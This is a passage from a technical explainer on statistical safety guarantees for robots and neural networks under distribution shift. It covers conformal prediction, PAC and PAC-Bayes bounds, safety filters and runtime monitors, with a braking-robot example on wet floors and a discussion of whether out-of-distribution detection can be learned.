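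A method by Gibbs and co-authors lets the groups overlap, so one run can count as both "fast" and "on tiles". Hore and Barber shift the new input slightly at random and give a guarantee for the shifted input, which amounts to averaging over a neighbourhood. Lee and Ren's method limits the root mean square of such local miss rates, which keeps the rate low in most neighbourhoods. All these guarantees still assume that the new case comes from P.

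### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

If P and the deployment distribution Q differ only in how often each input occurs, the developers can correct for the difference. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is the density of input x under Q divided by its density under P. Tibshirani and colleagues give calibration example i and the new case x the weights

*p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)) and p_new = w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)),*

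where the sum runs over the calibration examples. The threshold is the smallest value at which the calibration scores up to that value have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The weight p_new counts as a score of infinity. If w is 1 everywhere, every weight is 1/(n + 1) and the method is the ordinary one.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they used a quarter of the data to fit a linear model and another quarter for calibration. They then drew a shifted test set from the remaining half by favouring certain frequencies and airflow conditions. The target coverage was 90%.

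| Test data and method | Average share of outcomes inside the prediction set |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, weighted with the true ratio | 90.8% |

The correction restored average coverage, but results varied more between trials because a few heavily weighted examples determined the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight. Suppose 10% of the robot's 1,000 logged runs were fast, but half the runs at a new site are fast. Fast runs get a weight of 5 and slow runs a weight of 0.56, so the effective sample size is only about 360.

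Pournaderi shows that the loss can be smaller than a worst-case calculation suggests. In one example, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but 1% of the new one, so its likelihood ratio is about 21. Under a worst-case bound, 1,000 calibration examples would count as 48. With a miss rate of 5%, Pournaderi's bound uses the average ratio over the 5% of the new population where the ratio is largest, so the same examples count as about 190.

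Estimating the likelihood ratio also requires a large sample of inputs from Q, though not their outcomes. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that using an estimated ratio lowers the marginal coverage probability by at most half the ratio's average absolute error under P.

Weighting fails for states that are missing from the data. If a fifth of the runs in a building cross wet floor and none of the runs in the data did, the ratio for wet floors is 0.2 divided by zero. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that any set of inputs with probability zero under P also have probability zero under Q. A finite ratio can also make the method uninformative. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.01, a new state whose ratio is above about 10 puts more than 1% of the weight on infinity, so its prediction set contains every distance.

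An infinite threshold on wet floors would at least be valid. But if the developers estimate the ratio from speed readings alone, and the robot drives at the same speeds as before, the estimated ratio will be 1 everywhere. The threshold will stay at 0.32 m because the weights cannot correct for concept shift.

### What the total variation bound allows

Another approach is to keep the ordinary threshold and work out how much the shift can lower coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that, as with other statistical guarantees, the coverage probability falls by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

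Suppose 5% of the robot's runs move to wet floors and the rest stay as they were. The total variation distance is 0.05, so the coverage probability is at least

**0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94.**

This bound doesn't limit how many of the wet runs exceed the threshold. If all of them do, the overall coverage probability is about 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, and if none do, it is about 0.9905. The bound holds in both cases, even though in the first the robot never stops in time on a wet floor.

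The developers also cannot compensate by choosing a stricter threshold, because to keep 99% after a shift of 0.05, they would have to calibrate at 104%. This correction works only if the shift is smaller than the allowed miss rate. With a 90% target, for instance, they could calibrate at 95%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that also allows the calibration examples to differ from one another, as they do when conditions drift over time. The developers fix a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each example in advance, usually giving more weight to recent ones. The loss is then at most

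*Σ w_i · d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),*

where d_i is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with example i and the new case swapped. For independent data, d_i is at most twice the distance between the two individual distributions. Applied to the robot with equal weights, this gives a guarantee of only about 0.89 instead of 0.94. But it can be much more useful under drift, because old examples with a large d_i can have weights near zero. Unlike weighting by an assumed likelihood ratio, this method also keeps its full guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable after all.

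Correia and Louizos say that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the densities. Their substitutes don't need labels, but they still require a sample of inputs from the deployment distribution Q, and they limit only the average loss over all possible target levels.

### Robust versions need an assumed size of shift

Robust conformal prediction guarantees the target for every distribution within a chosen distance r of the calibration distribution. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write the new threshold as

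*q_rob = q + Δ(r),*

where the margin Δ grows with r and depends on how the developers measure distance between distributions.

The margin is easy to calculate if r limits how far any single score can move. At 2 m/s, the stopping distance is 0.23 m on the roughest dry floor and 0.68 m on the mopped floor, so wetting the floor adds at most 0.45 m. With r = 0.45 m, the threshold rises from 0.32 m to 0.77 m. The new threshold covers the mopped floor but is 9 cm longer than the robot ever needs there, and the robot would have to start braking much earlier on every floor. r came from the stopping-distance formula and a friction coefficient of 0.3, neither of which is in the logs.

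Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that r cannot be determined without prior knowledge. To keep r small, they assume that the shift depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative model to produce calibration scores for the observed value, so r only has to cover that model's error. If they have no data for a new value, they pool data from the nearest values available. This is reasonable for slightly denser traffic, but the robot's dry-floor logs contain no data from conditions close to a wet floor.

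They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles in ten environments that differed increasingly from the calibration data. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, a threshold from one fixed environment led to frequent safety violations. With both robust versions, the predictions met the 90% target in all ten environments, and there were almost no collisions. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions even when the prediction sets were wrong, so a low collision rate alone doesn't show that the predictions met their target.

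### Learning from errors after they occur

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, enlarges its prediction sets when coverage so far is below the target and shrinks them when it is above. This controls the error rate in the long run even if the distribution keeps changing, with no assumption about the size of the shift.

The guarantee applies to an average over time and, as Rahaman and colleagues point out, does not ensure safety at each moment. A miss rate of 1% over 10,000 runs allows 100 misses in a row while the floor is wet from mopping. The method also adjusts only after observing each true outcome. This suits forecasts of electricity demand, where a miss costs money and the next forecast can be better. For the braking robot, a miss may be a collision, and the threshold grows only after it has happened.

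### When the planner changes how others behave

A robot can also cause a distribution shift by using its own prediction sets. Suppose a car keeps clear of a zone around a pedestrian's predicted path, but developers collected its calibration data while it drove without such a zone. Once the car gives the pedestrian more room, the pedestrian walks differently, and the data no longer describe how the pedestrian behaves. Recalibrating changes the size of the zone, which changes the car's driving, which changes the pedestrian's path again.

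Binny and Dixit tested the effect in simulations in which vehicles had to cross paths without colliding. A neural network predicted each vehicle's movements, and prediction sets determined how much distance to keep. In the two-vehicle simulation, only one vehicle used prediction sets, and the allowed miss rate was 15%. In the three-vehicle simulation, all three used them, and the allowed rate was 10%. The standard method calibrated once on 1,000 recorded interactions. The iterative methods used batches of 250 and recalibrated after each one under the vehicles' new behaviour.

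| Method | Two vehicles: predictions missed | Two vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: predictions missed | Three vehicles: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction sets | – | 43.0% | – | 35.2% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Recalibrated, predictor also retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

With three vehicles, the standard method missed four times as often as allowed. With two, it hardly ever missed but was so cautious that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other and never reached their goals. The same kind of shift can therefore make prediction sets either too small or too large, and developers cannot tell which from the original calibration data.

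The table gives miss rates for individual predictions, but Binny and Dixit calibrated for the largest error in a whole run. A run fails if any of its predictions misses, so the failure rate per run is probably higher than the miss rate in the table. The 7.1% in the last row therefore does not show that the method met its 10% limit, which applies to whole runs.

The theory guarantees the target only once recalibration has settled, which will happen if each round changes the behaviour less than the previous one did. In the three-vehicle test, the simpler iterative method seemed to settle after four rounds, but the prediction sets started to change again in later rounds.

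### Allowing for the next policy in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, seek a guarantee for every round, including those before the process settles. They assume a limit on how strongly other agents react. If the car's control commands change by at most d at any moment, the pedestrian's path changes by at most β·d. A threshold q from data under the old policy then becomes valid for the new one after adding a margin:

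*r_new ≥ q + β · (change in policy).*

The new policy depends on r_new, so both sides of the inequality contain the unknown. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also assume that the policy changes by at most L for each unit of change in the radius r. With κ = βL below 1, the smallest safe radius when q is below the old radius r_old is

**r_new = (q + κ·r_old) / (1 + κ).**

In one simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others with κ = 0.6 and an initial radius of 8 m. The first batch of data gave q = 1.31 m. Under the formula, the radius can then be reduced to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, after which the quadcopter has to collect new data before reducing it further. This makes the start slow and cautious, and the first radius must already be safe.

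The other simulation involved a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was for the pedestrian to stay within the predicted zone in 90% of them. The predictor ignored the pedestrian's reaction by design. With standard split conformal prediction, that share fell to almost zero. Recalibrating without the extra margin also brought it close to zero in the early rounds, though it recovered later. Recalibrating with the margin kept it at the target throughout, and the radius settled at about 0.78 m, compared with about 0.54 m for the standard method.

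A pedestrian can leave the predicted zone without being hit, particularly when stepping away from the car. The quadcopters remained safe in every run under all the methods tested. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among agents that did the same, so they reacted little to changes in the first one's policy. The effect of this kind of shift therefore depends on how strongly others respond, which β measures. The theorem that the radius will settle also requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopter's radius settled at about 1 m with κ at 0.6, where the theorem does not apply.

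*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this approach to teams of robots. The errors of robots on the same mission depend on one another, so a mission with six robots counts as one calibration example rather than six. In a simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together, and each type needed a margin for the difference between the commanded and the actual force. The target was for all drones of a type to stay within their margin in at least 90% of missions, with 95% confidence. After five rounds of 500 missions, the observed rates were 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones.

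Both rates are well above the target, as expected, because the method adds a margin for the worst possible reaction. Cherenson and Panagou could calculate that reaction because they had written the equations for the simulated drones and set limits on every unknown force. Nobody has such equations for pedestrians, so developers would have to estimate β from observed behaviour.

The extra margin also covers only changes caused by the system's own new policy. If somebody mops the floor between two rounds and the policy stays the same, the margin is zero. Data from the wet floor would raise the threshold in the next round, but the robot would have to collect that data by driving on the wet floor with the old threshold.

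## What do PAC bounds promise about environments not yet seen?

Developers can also run the finished system many times and count its failures. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound uses that count to set an upper limit on the failure rate. With high confidence, the limit holds for new runs drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. Like conformal prediction, this method needs no model of the world.

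### No failures in 1,000 runs

If the braking robot fails at a rate of ε under P, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − ε)^N. Developers who see none can rule out every rate for which this chance is below δ. The limit is therefore

**ε = 1 − δ^(1/N).**

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives the familiar limit of about 0.3%.

Raising the confidence, 1 − δ, takes little extra data, but ruling out rarer failures takes far more. At 99.9% confidence, the same 1,000 runs still give a limit of 0.69% on the failure rate.

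| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

At 100 runs a day, three million runs would take about 82 years.

The formula assumes independent runs, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose the 1,000 runs took place in ten buildings, and the floor of each building determines whether the robot fails there. The logs then contain only ten independent results, and the limit is 26%. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) points out that measurements along a robot's path are strongly correlated, so taking them more often may add little information. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that allows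 for such dependence by using the mixing time, which is roughly how long a process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

### When 5% of runs are on wet floors

Suppose 5% of the runs in deployment cross wet floors and the rest resemble the logs. The logs put no limit on failures on wet floors, so the worst case is

**0.95 × 0.3% + 5% ≈ 5.3%.**

A million dry runs would lower this only to 5.0%. But 59 failure-free runs in the building itself would give a limit just under 5% on their own, because they would come from Q. About three of those runs would cross wet floors, so the robot might crash while collecting the data.

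### Choosing a controller with the same data

The zero-failure bound applies to a controller fixed before the runs. If developers try 50 controllers on the same 1,000 runs and keep one that never failed, a lucky result is more likely. Dividing δ by 50 corrects for this and raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.69%. A neural network has too many possible settings for this correction to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of candidates with a measure of how much the data changed the developers' choice.

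Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply such bounds to robots. By "environment" they mean everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as an obstacle field, gusts of wind or an object to grasp. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, which in most of their examples is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The method has three steps:

1. Before seeing any data, choose a prior W₀, which is a probability distribution over controllers.
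2. Sample N environments independently from P and calculate each controller's cost in them, usually by simulation.
3. Choose a posterior W, a new distribution that favours controllers with low costs. In use, the robot draws its controller at random from W.

With confidence 1 − δ over the sampled environments,

**C_P(W) ≤ C_S(W) + √[(KL(W‖W₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].**

C_P is the average cost in new environments from P, and C_S is the average cost in the N sampled ones. The KL divergence is the average of ln(W/W₀) under W. It is zero if W equals W₀, and it grows as W concentrates on controllers that had little probability under W₀. The algorithm chooses W to make the right-hand side small, so it moves away from the prior W₀ only if the training cost falls enough to offset the larger divergence.

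If W₀ assigns equal probability to 50 controllers, the KL divergence is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is then at most 0.08. Majumdar and colleagues use a tighter version of the inequality for their final bounds.

The bound limits the average failure rate across controllers, so a particular controller may fail more often. A 12% limit would allow one controller in ten to fail every time, provided the others failed only 2% of the time. Majumdar and colleagues leave guarantees for a single fixed controller to future work.

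### Two meanings of "novel"

The full title of their paper refers to policies that generalise to "novel environments", meaning new draws from the same distribution as the training environments. In their main simulation, each environment contained 20 to 40 cylinders at random positions. The robot will almost never meet the same arrangement twice, so every test environment is novel in this sense.

Every dry arrangement of cylinders may be new to the robot, but a wet floor is novel in a different sense. If P never produces wet floors, the bound puts no limit on failures on them.

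Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a learner that must locate a hidden rectangle by testing whether individual points lie inside it. If all the points come from one fixed square, testing more of them lets the learner locate the rectangle's edges within the square more precisely, but never reveals any part of the rectangle outside the square.

### Bounds and measured success rates

In the cylinder simulation, a wheeled robot drove at 2.5 m/s for five seconds and steered using distance readings along 20 rays. The prior gave equal probability to 50 steering rules. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true collision rate from another 100,000 environments.

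| Training environments | Upper limit on collision rate (99% confidence) | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More data hardly improved the robot's driving but brought the limit much closer to the true rate. A more flexible set of steering rules, trained on 100 environments, lowered the true rate to 7.5% but raised the limit to 22.4%.

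In another simulation, a neural network used depth images to decide where a robot arm should grip an object. After training on 2,000 objects from ShapeNet, a database of 3D models, it had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%. It succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 other objects. The same network trained without the KL term succeeded on 78.0% and had no guarantee.

In these simulations, the test environments came from the training distribution by design. Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone around real obstacles after training it in 1,000 simulated environments. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. But the guarantee covers only the simulated distribution, and 20 flights are too few to confirm that it holds for real obstacles. At 95% confidence, the flights show only that the real success rate is above about 72%. They also did not test a real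 obstacle sensor, because a computer calculated the distance readings from motion-tracking data.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to any deployment distribution Q for which KL(Q‖P) is at most a chosen number B. If p is the failure rate under P, the failure rate q under Q must then satisfy

*q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ B.*

They tested this with obstacles that were on average 11 cm larger in radius than in training, which corresponds to a B of about 0.08. With 5,000 training environments, the limit on the collision rate was 19.7% and the measured rate was 8.2%. With 10,000, the limit fell to 18.5%. Training on only 500 environments from Q, which had the larger obstacles, gave a lower limit of 17.0% under the ordinary bound, with one-twentieth as many environments as the larger sample from P.

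The obstacles ranged from 10 cm to 1.10 m in radius under both distributions, so the shift changed only how often each size occurred. If Q can produce something that P cannot, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, and no choice of B will cover the shift. Even when KL(Q‖P) is finite, the limit on the failure rate can be loose. If wet floors made up one run in 10,000 under P and 5% under Q, KL(Q‖P) would be about 0.26. If the failure rate under P were 0.3%, the inequality would limit the rate under Q to about 10%, roughly twice the 5.3% from the direct calculation.

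In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) instead use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. It can be finite even if P and Q have no states in common. If the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, a shift of size ρ raises the average cost by at most L·ρ. Herceg and Antunes simulated a simple linear system, whose equations give L, with a shift smaller than the assumed ρ. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was below the actual cost at every sample size, but the extended bound, which allows for the shift, held.

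For the braking robot, suppose every run is at 2 m/s, and mopping lowers the friction from 0.75 to 0.3 in 5% of runs. Then ρ is 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225. Over this range of friction, the stopping distance changes by at most 2.27 m per unit of friction, so the average stopping distance rises by at most 5.1 cm. The true rise is 2.0 cm. The steepest rate on dry floors, 0.57 m per unit of friction, is again too low for the wet floor. It would give a limit of 1.3 cm, which is less than the true rise.

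The average can also rise only slightly even though every wet run here ends in a collision. The method cannot limit collisions directly, because a collision cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a critical friction and so has no finite L.

### Combining generated and real environments

Real environments are scarce, but a generative model can supply as many as the developers want. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) use generated environments only for the prior. This prior gives equal probability to 50 controllers, each trained on a separate dataset of 50 generated environments. The researchers then use the real environments to choose W and calculate the bound.

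The bound remains valid even if the generator is unrealistic, because a PAC-Bayes prior does not have to be correct. A poor generator leads to poor controllers and therefore a weak guarantee. In the aircraft taxi proof, by contrast, the generator defined the domain, so its errors limited what the proof covered.

An earlier method, used as the baseline, built the prior from part of the real data. A simulated drone flew through obstacle courses, and the loss was the share of 12 planned movements that it failed to complete. The "real" courses were also simulated and had 23 obstacles each, while the generator's courses had 30.

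| "Real" courses | Limit with generator | True cost with generator | Limit with earlier method | True cost with earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% | 18.4% |

In a grasping task, the generator produced hollow cylinders and the real data were 500 mug models from ShapeNet. The guaranteed success rate was 94.6%, and a physical robot arm succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, but those attempts involved only ten mugs. Even if the arm had never failed, ten mugs would be too few to rule out a 25% failure rate among mugs in general.

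The braking robot's developers could add wet floors to a generator of synthetic environments, and the resulting controllers might well brake earlier. But the guarantee would still cover only the distribution that the real environments came from.

### Certifying an ensemble of safety filters

A safety filter lets the normal controller act until the system is about to enter a dangerous state, then takes over. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) train such filters by reinforcement learning and combine five of them. When all five predict danger, the filter with the highest estimated safety margin takes control.

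Tabbara and colleagues tested the ensemble on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. In 50 trials, the normal controller alone collided or left the road 46% of the time, compared with 4% for the ensemble. The individual filters failed between 2% and 22% of the time. The filter that failed most often was also the most cautious, and the researchers think it took over so early that the car reached states that were rare in the filter's training data.

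They use conformal prediction to decide when a filter should take over, but acknowledge that changing this point also changes which states the car meets. They therefore certify the finished system separately. They draw N starting states independently from the deployment distribution, run the system from each, and count the k runs that fail. According to their theorem, the probability of a safe run follows the distribution

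**Beta(N − k, k + 1).**

With no failures in N trials, the distribution's 5% quantile is 0.05^(1/N), the same as the zero-failure bound. With two failures in 50 trials, the probability of a safe run is at least about 88%, at 95% confidence.

The theorem needs careful reading because the true probability is a fixed number. In the proof, the miss rate is also chosen after the failures are counted, but the conformal result used there assumes a rate fixed in advance. The lower limits are still valid because they equal the Clopper–Pearson limits, the standard exact confidence limits for a proportion.

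The certificate assumes that the developers can sample from the true deployment distribution. In the experiment, this distribution was uniform over fixed ranges of starting positions and speeds, and the other two vehicles never changed speed. On a real road, dangerous starting states may be more common, and other drivers may brake.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) advises readers to check whether such a distribution arises naturally from the problem or somebody constructed it, for example by sampling a set uniformly. Suppose the braking robot's developers sample speeds uniformly from 0 to 2 m/s and friction uniformly from 0.3 to 0.9. Only about 1.2% of these combinations lead to a collision, but in a building where the robot always crosses wet floors at top speed, every run ends in a collision.

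### Rare failures inside the domain

A PAC bound of 2% would be correct for this uniform distribution, but it would be impossible to prove the robot safe over the same set of speeds and frictions, because a single combination that causes a collision refutes the claim. Requiring safety for every combination matters if an attacker or a different building can make a rare combination common.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes an algorithm that searches for boxes of inputs in which, with high confidence, at least 99.5% of the points are safe. An exact check of 252 such boxes found unsafe points in two of them. A proof that every point in each box was safe would have had to exclude those points.

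PAC bounds have an advantage over proofs about a set of environments when developers have overlooked a hazard. If P includes occasional oil spills, some test runs will probably cross them, and any resulting failures will count even if nobody thought of oil. A proof over a set that leaves out oil provides no information about those runs.

### Proving safety on D and sampling the rest

The two methods work well together. As shown earlier, a proof on D gives Q(failure) ≤ Q(x outside D). Fresh samples from Q can bound Q(x outside D), which logs from P cannot do. Suppose the developers record speed and friction for 1,000 independently chosen runs in the new building. If every run lies inside D, the failure rate there is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If ten lie outside, the bound rises to about 1.7%.

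This requires measuring friction but does not require any crashes. The developers could measure the floors separately and let the robot drive slowly, provided they know how fast it will travel later. They must also fix D before taking the sample.

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, also estimate the probability of a proved region from a separate sample, using Clopper–Pearson limits. They then use the proof to tighten an ordinary PAC bound. They report that, with 100 test cases, proving a region that holds 21% of the probability halves the bound's margin over the measured error. That gain is doubtful because the number of errors in a random sample depends only on the overall error rate, not on where the errors lie. A proof therefore doesn't make the same count more informative.

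A proof helps developers decide where to test. If they know that at most 5% of runs fall outside D, they can draw all their tests from those runs. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the failure rate outside D is at most 0.3%, so the overall rate is at most 0.05 × 0.3% = 0.015%. Without the proof, they would need about 20,000 failure-free tests to establish the same limit. The braking robot would fail its first top-speed test on a wet floor, but the developers could run that test in a test hall.

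Where a proof is infeasible inside D, a PAC bound can replace it. Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing the familiar inputs into boxes, with a separate PAC bound for the error rate in each box and another for the chance that a future input falls outside all of them. They leave combining these bounds to future work, but one simple method is to add the two risks. If the error rate is at most 1% in every box and at most 2% of inputs fall outside, the overall error rate is at most 3%. The chances that the individual bounds are wrong also add up, so with 50 boxes and δ = 0.001 for each, the chance that at least one box's bound is wrong can be as high as 5%.

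These bounds apply to the distribution Q that the developers sampled from. If the building's cleaners start mopping a week after the sampling, the sample describes the building as it was before, and the bounds no longer apply.

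## Can a runtime monitor tell when a guarantee no longer applies?

If the cleaners start mopping after the developers have taken their sample, the guarantee no longer applies, and somebody has to notice. A runtime monitor does this automatically by checking a stated condition during operation. If the condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm or starts a fallback. Developers can then accept a guarantee with a narrow domain, provided the monitor detects when the system has left that domain.

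### A proof that depends on a monitor

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to a driving network developed by Audi. The network, a standby for another system, takes a camera image and computes the next waypoint and the direction the car should take. The researchers wanted to prove properties such as "when the road bends to the right, the network never steers far to the left".

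Nobody can define a right bend in terms of pixel values, and the whole network was too large to verify. Cheng and colleagues dealt with both problems by working close to the network's output:

1. They chose a late layer, whose neurons hold a condensed description of the image.
2. They trained a small second network, the bend detector, to tell from these neurons whether the road bends to the right. People had labelled its training images.
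3. They ran the training images through the main network and recorded the smallest and largest value of each late-layer neuron, for example −0.1 and 0.6. Together these ranges form a box.
4. They used a verifier to search the box for values at which the bend detector reports a right bend while the main network steers far left.
5. In operation, a monitor compares the neurons' values with the box and raises an alarm if any value lies outside.

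If the search finds nothing, no image whose neuron values lie in the box can produce that combination of outputs, even if the image is unlike any in the training data. The domain is a set of neuron values, so the monitor can check exactly whether the current input belongs to it. The activation patterns described earlier allow a similar check, but they record only whether each neuron is active.

The box keeps out unrealistic inputs, such as the textureless images that the verifier found when the researchers allowed every possible pixel value. But the box was often still too large, because it allows combinations of neuron values that never occurred together. In some cases, the researchers also recorded the range of the difference between the values of neighbouring neurons to exclude such combinations.

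The images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never steers far left on a right bend, but could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on one. They suspect that the main reason is a limitation of the network itself.

A program could enforce the rule without the proof, by comparing the two networks' outputs and overriding a far-left command whenever the detector reports a right bend. The developers know from the proof, before deployment, that no such override will be needed while the values stay in the box.

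### The bend detector can be wrong

The proof applies to images that the detector classifies as right bends. To turn this into a statement about roads, Cheng and colleagues assume perfect generalisation, meaning that if the detector is right about every training image, it is right about every possible image. The proof does not support this assumption, and the monitor does not check it.

One proposal for an imperfect detector is a weaker guarantee that holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the detector misses it. The network must also behave safely on any training images that the detector gets wrong. The value of γ can be small just because bends are rare, since it counts missed bends as a share of all images. If 2% of images show a right bend, a detector that misses every one has a γ of 2%. The guarantee would then hold with 98% probability,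 although the proof covered no bends. The share of bends that the detector misses would be more informative, but developers can estimate it only for the kinds of bends in their data.

The researchers could not train a useful detector for some conditions. Their detector for traffic in adjacent lanes, which used the late-layer neurons, did hardly better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard information that its output does not need. This also limits the monitor, because a change in the scene that the earlier layers filter out cannot push any late-layer value outside the box.

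### How often the box raises a false alarm

Cheng and colleagues do not calculate a false-alarm rate, but the ranking argument behind conformal prediction provides one. Suppose the developers record n images, and a new image is exchangeable with them. For any one neuron, the new value exceeds all the recorded values with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and the same limit applies to falling below all of them. With d neurons, the probabilities add up to at most

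**P(false alarm) ≤ 2d/(n + 1).**

For 5 neurons and 1,000 images, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 10/1,001, or about 1%. Also recording the four differences between neighbouring neurons raises the limit to 1.8%. A layer of 1,000 neurons would need about 200,000 images for a limit of 1%. The true rate may be much lower, since several neurons often leave their ranges on the same image. Still, at ten images per second, a rate of 1% would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

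The calculation requires images that played no part in training. Cheng and colleagues used the training images, and because the network has adapted to those, new images may fall outside the box more often than the formula allows. Images from a single drive also share the same weather and road, so an image from another drive may not be exchangeable with them.

### Why there is no similar limit on missed alarms

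A novel input is not exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the ranking argument does not apply to it. Its neuron values could lie anywhere, and if they lie inside the box, the monitor misses the input. The recorded data cannot rule out that this happens for every novel input.

A monitor on the braking robot could compare its speed and distance readings with the ranges in the logs. With two readings and 1,000 runs, the false-alarm rate is at most 4/1,001, or 0.4%. At top speed on the mopped floor, both readings stay within range, so the monitor raises no alarm and the robot hits the obstacle. A more sophisticated monitor would do no better with the same two readings, because they are identical on wet and dry floors. However, the range monitor raises an alarm at 2.05 m/s on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.9, where the robot stops within 0.24 m.

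### When can a detector learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked under what conditions any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. The learner trains only on familiar inputs. It then has to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones in a mixture where a share α comes from an unknown, unfamiliar distribution. The task is learnable if, as the training sample grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest error that any available detector could achieve, at a rate that does not depend on which of the permitted distributions the learner faces.

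If every pair of distributions is permitted, the task is not learnable for any set of detectors that offers a real choice, because the two distributions may overlap. When both can produce the same input, the best answer depends on which produces it more often, and the training data contain no information about that. The robot's readings are an extreme case, since wet and dry runs overlap completely.

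Learning can be impossible even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this, under mild conditions, for any set of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is enough to make learning possible. For fully connected neural networks, they find that the task is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

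Digital images do meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images in the MNIST format, and a learner given only the fact that the distributions don't overlap cannot safely accept any image outside its training data.

Fang and colleagues also show that if the input space is bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, learning is possible exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that for each familiar distribution, a single detector is close to the best one whatever the unfamiliar distribution is. They conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

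### A weaker kind of learning

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results are more pessimistic than necessary. Fang and colleagues require uniform learning, in which a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every permitted distribution. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm still reaches the desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution.

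| What the developers know in advance | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | impossible | impossible |
| The two are further apart than a known distance τ | possible | possible if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one density has a known limit on how sharply it can change | possible | possible if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
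| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | impossible in two or more dimensions | impossible in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar distribution has a density | possible | impossible in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result and refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that, in that case, no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of distributions. If 20% of inputs are unfamiliar (α = 0.2), this bound is 16%, while a detector that calls every input familiar has an error rate of 20%.

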